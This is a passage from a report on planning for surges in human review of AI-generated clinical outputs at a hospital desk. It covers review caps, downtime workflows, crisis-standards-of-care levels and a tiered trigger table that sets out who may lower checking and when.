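At the example desk, the cap would be 300 minutes of checks an hour, which leaves 30 outputs unchecked at the end of the peak. Reviewers no longer rush their checks by default to clear them, so someone has to choose whether they wait, go to an outside reviewer, go back to the ward, or take effect unchecked. The main benefit, according to *Flow-by-Flow*, is that others can then examine and challenge that choice. The paper suggests setting the cap below the workload at which error rates begin to rise, then using planted errors to detect any later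 decline in reviewers' accuracy.

The paper is about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. It excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls the caseload and may be able to hire enough reviewers. Its long-run forecasts therefore don't apply to the example desk, but its result about the cap is arithmetic and holds anywhere. It proposes limiting excess submissions by making submitters spend their own time on each extra one, which would be indefensible for sick patients. Hospitals in a crisis cannot put off caring for patients (California Hospital Association, 2020), but they can refuse an AI draft and treat the patient without it.

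### Returning to manual work

Doing the work by hand would cut the example desk's capacity from 50 outputs an hour to 37.5, so it is a poor response to a long queue. It makes sense when the tool is faulty, for example if a software update introduces so many errors that checking an output takes longer than writing it by hand.

Staff need a practised way of working without the tool. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Downtime Toolkit* notes that hospitals have often adopted new technology faster than they have learned to manage unplanned computer failures. ONC, the US government's health IT office, advises hospitals to design substitute workflows with practising clinicians and keep those workflows up to date. A hospital could start from the radiology downtime procedures that ASPR TRACIE, a US government source of emergency planning advice, has collected.

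### Who may lower the level of checking

US hospitals already have a framework for deciding when care may fall below the usual standard. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013) defines three levels of capacity, which the last column applies to AI checks:

| Level | Care | Checks of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Usual spaces, staff and supplies | The usual reviewers complete every required check |
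| Contingency | Unusual arrangements, but equivalent care | Other people check, or the output waits longer |
| Crisis | Below the usual standard, but the best possible in the circumstances | Some outputs take effect after a shorter check, or none |

The hospital should be most careful about moving from contingency to crisis standards. In a disaster, a state government formally declares crisis standards, which gives clinicians specific legal powers and protections, as the Washington State Nurses Association's *What are crisis standards of care* explains. The National Academies' *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) reserves the term for pervasive or catastrophic disasters, such as a pandemic or an earthquake, so an ordinary busy day does not qualify. A hospital that lowers its checks on its own authority lacks that legal protection, so a law such as Texas SB 1188, which requires practitioners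 to review every record the law covers, still applies.

In a disaster, the incident commander, who runs the hospital's emergency response, activates the crisis plan. The Institute of Medicine recommends that a committee of clinical and administrative leaders advise the commander. The American Hospital Association (2021) says such decisions should not rest with one person or even a few. It recommends that the medical team and hospital leaders adopt the criteria in advance and that the board approve them. For AI checks, the board would approve a list of outputs that may go unchecked, and the people on duty would decide only whether to use it. Neither a reviewer with a long queue nor the desk's manager, who may have to answer for turnaround times, should make that decision alone.

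The Institute of Medicine's *Indicators and Triggers* (2013) distinguishes scripted triggers, which staff act on immediately, from those that need expert judgment. For example, when a tornado hit a Minneapolis neighbourhood in 2011, no hospital in the city activated its disaster plan, because early reports showed mostly minor injuries. Queue lengths need similar interpretation, since ten waiting reports on suspected strokes are more urgent than ten waiting discharge letters. Contingency steps take little effort and are easy to reverse, so a set queue length can trigger them automatically. Somebody senior has to look at what is in the queue before the crisis step is triggered.

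Each step also needs a rule for ending it. The desk should restart paused tools gradually. A three-hour pause at the example desk would hold back 36 outputs, and if the software produced them all at 1 p.m., they would more than double the average backlog.

A search in December 2026 found no published hospital surge plan that covers checking AI outputs, though hospitals may have unpublished ones. The closest real cases are Michigan's pause and the extra radiology shifts. Hospitals could add these checks to their existing surge plans, which ASPR TRACIE organises around space, staff, supplies and systems.

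### A one-page plan for the example desk

The first trigger is 10 outputs waiting, which is 12 minutes of work for the five reviewers. By the Erlang C formula, a backlog that long would occur by chance about 6% of the time in normal hours. The plan therefore also requires at least 50 arrivals in the past hour, which happens in about 7% of normal hours and 90% of peak hours. The second trigger is 20 outputs waiting, because two helpers who arrived on time would have kept the average backlog to 15. The third trigger depends on how many outputs the desk can still clear before 5 p.m.

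The crisis trigger depends only on urgent outputs, because the desk will already have postponed everything else. Each reviewer can check 10 outputs an hour. If half of the 60 outputs arriving each hour at peak are urgent, they would fill all the time of three reviewers. With all five reviewers on duty, it would take 50 urgent outputs an hour to fill their time.

| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Ends when |
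|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Fewer than 10 waiting | Nobody needs to | Five reviewers check everything, at 6 minutes on average | – |
| Contingency 1 | 10 waiting and at least 50 arrivals in the past hour | Senior reviewer on shift | Call two helpers, check urgent outputs first, postpone those on the approved list | Fewer than 5 are waiting and fewer than 50 arrived in the past hour |
| Contingency 2 | 20 waiting | Senior reviewer, who informs the duty medical director | Pause optional tools or raise their thresholds | As above, then restart one tool at a time |
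| Contingency 3 | More than 10 waiting for each normal hour left before 5 p.m. (40 at 1 p.m., 20 at 3 p.m.) | Duty medical director | Stop accepting non-urgent drafts, ask wards to write their own, book an evening reviewer | The desk can clear the backlog by 5 p.m. |
| Crisis | At least 10 urgent arrivals an hour per reviewer for half an hour, and no helper available within 30 minutes | Duty medical director and a senior clinician from outside the desk | Release only the kinds of output on the board's list, hold the rest | Enough reviewers arrive, or after two hours unless both renew it |

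Four rules apply at every level:

- The senior reviewer logs the time, the number waiting, the reviewers on duty, who decided and when the step ended.
- The software marks every output released without a check, and reviewers examine all of them by the end of the next working day. Twenty such outputs would take two hours.
- The board's list includes only outputs that have passed an audit like the one described in the previous section and that no law requires a person to check first. If the list is empty, clinicians treat patients without the unchecked outputs.
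- The hospital reviews the log every month and recalculates the triggers whenever staffing or review times change. If the desk calls helpers on most days, as the example desk would with only five reviewers at its peak, the hospital schedules more reviewers.
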